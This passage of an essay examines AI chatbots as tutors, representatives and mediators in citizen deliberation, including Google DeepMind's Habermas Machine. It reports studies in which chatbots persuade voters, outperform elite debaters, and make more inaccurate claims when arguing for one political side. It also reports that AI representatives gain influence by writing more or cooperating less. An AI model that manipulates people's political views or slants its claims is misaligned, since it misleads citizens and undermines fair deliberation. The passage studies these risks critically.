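A model may also make more errors when arguing for one side than for the other. In experiments around recent national elections, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to The Spokesman-Review, chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. An organiser who has one model write both the pros and the cons should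 therefore check each list separately.

Human experts may struggle to compete with an AI system on the same panel. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, an AI system did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Organisers could easily set a word limit, but it would also reduce how much participants could learn.

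Velez and colleagues think such experiments exaggerate the danger to democracies, because in ordinary life nobody has to discuss politics with a chatbot. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had designed. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes in this group moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and four in ten of its members never saw UBI mentioned. Another group had a single conversation that openly argued against their view, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

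The small effect is less reassuring for deliberations, because organisers choose a topic and ask people to spend hours on it, so participants can't escape a slanted tutor by talking about something else. Of the effects Velez and colleagues measured, the 0.168 for social media seems the most relevant, because people discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot and had not been told about its slant. Participants in a deliberation would also talk to one another and question experts, which none of these experiments tested.

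Telling participants that a text came from an AI system may not make it less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). Warning them that the system is politically biased can. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which most academic economists disagreed with them. Warnings that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party made it less persuasive. But the chatbot was instructed to be truthful and defend the economists' consensus, so the warnings also made people less willing to accept a correction.

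### The case for AI tutors

Despite these risks, a chatbot can give every participant as much time as they want for very little money, whereas the Scottish wind farm jurors had to share each witness's question time. A chatbot will also explain a term repeatedly, and participants who are embarrassed to ask in public can ask it privately. Users of a voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) said it made difficult terms easier, and most agreed that they understood politics better afterwards.

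AI-Voyager's users also asked useful questions. Gaikwad and colleagues had 24 people aged 18 to 24 use it to explore two AI bills they knew almost nothing about. After a few minutes, most asked how the rules would work in practice. One wanted to know what would happen to certain data after a 60-day retention period, a gap that a legislator could fix. That participant had found the issue by clicking on a question the system suggested, so the tutor had also helped set the agenda. Participants trusted answers more because they had citations, but rarely opened them. One participant who praised the citations as a way to cross-check said they had not checked any.

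AI tutoring is also not equally available to all, because people differ in how much they gain and in whether they would take part at all. Daily users of chatbots had more than twice the odds of reporting a large gain from the voting-advice chatbot as people who rarely or never used one. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 Germans saw descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as summarising arguments, with each task randomly attributed to a human or an AI system. When a task was attributed to AI, people were less willing to take part (by 0.30 points, from an average of about 4) and expected a poorer deliberation (by 0.29). These differences are small, roughly 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People objected to AI summarising and organising arguments, but accepted it for fact-checking about as readily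 as they accepted humans.

People who saw large benefits in AI showed no such penalty, while people worried about its risks showed a larger one than average. If an AI tutor deters worried people from taking part, the panel will be too favourable to AI before it reads any material. The respondents only imagined taking part, and some might change their minds after trying it, but people invited to a real panel also have to decide before they have tried it.

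### Representatives that deliberate for people

An AI system could take participants' place in the discussion rather than only tutor them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. 746 Americans used three methods, in random order, to divide budgets among AI safety priorities, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

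| Method | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| AI representatives | An agent interviewed the person, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

"Direct discussion" included no other humans, so the study can't show how AI representatives compare with an ordinary panel. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. They also rated direct discussion and AI representatives about equally fair.

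An agent representing a person defends the opinion that person gave in an interview before the debate. In Kitcher's terms, that opinion is untutored. Participants revised their own budgets by 13.9 points on average after the debate, but their agents had already argued for the old ones.

Influence also depended on things that have little to do with the merits of an argument. In 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people, agents had more effect on the final budget if they were told to write more or cooperate less, or if they spoke later. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other companies' models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. An organiser who sets the speaking order, or a participant who can afford a better model, could therefore change the result.

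Anthis and colleagues suggest that representatives could discuss confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This might help in the case where only the engineer knows why an agent sometimes pays twice. But the company would supply the documents, and perhaps the model and instructions too, and the people represented could not read what had persuaded their representatives.

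### The dispute over the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's best-known system for deliberation, the "Habermas Machine", mediates between people but does little to inform them. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write an opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The software then holds a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the machine writes a revised version.

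In experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues value the machine mainly because it could let very large numbers of people deliberate. They contrast it with the American consultation on who should receive donated kidneys, which produced a widely praised policy but took 20 years.

Critics object that members write to a machine and rank what it returns but never argue with one another, so a change of mind doesn't come from citizens exchanging reasons. The critics also think the designers misread Habermas by making agreement the goal, and they distrust a technology company that offers to repair democracy while it profits from controlling public communication. Tessler and colleagues answer some of this criticism by limiting the machine's role. They leave live discussion to other people or systems,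 and an organiser could use the machine after a group had talked.

The more important gap for tutoring is that the experiments didn't include any. DeepMind tested the machine on a representative British sample in three weekly one-hour sessions. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), these sessions lacked the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. People can discuss the voting age without a briefing, but most would need one to discuss an AI agent's permissions. A mediator that combines uninformed opinions may produce a statement that everyone likes but that rests on a mistake.

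The machine also has framing power, because members learn what their group thinks from its statement. After the round of criticism, it gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. People would disagree about whether this is desirable, but organisers should decide it openly. They could adjust the weighting by changing the rule that combines the rankings.

### Whether several models would help

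Using models from several makers would reduce any one maker's power. Anthis and colleagues found bigger differences in influence between companies' models than among five of Google's, so adding a model from a second maker adds more variety than adding another from the same maker. Organisers could give three models the same documents and instructions, and have a person investigate any consideration that only one model raised. They could also assign models to small groups at random. If the groups reached similar verdicts, the choice of maker probably mattered little.

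But agreement between models, like agreement among the five security engineers, would be weaker evidence than it seemed. The models learn from much of the same text, and more than one of them showed the preference for machine-written prose. Their makers also all benefit if the public is comfortable with AI. Chatbots from three rival companies might give different answers about which company is safest, yet all leave out the option of not selling companion chatbots.

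Giving AI tutors different instructions and documents would probably add more variety than using tutors from different makers. One tutor could answer from a brief by a companion chatbot company and another from a brief by the company's critics. The critics would have to choose their own documents and write their own instructions. Participants would still need to ask a human expert with no stake in AI sales what all the AI tutors had left out.
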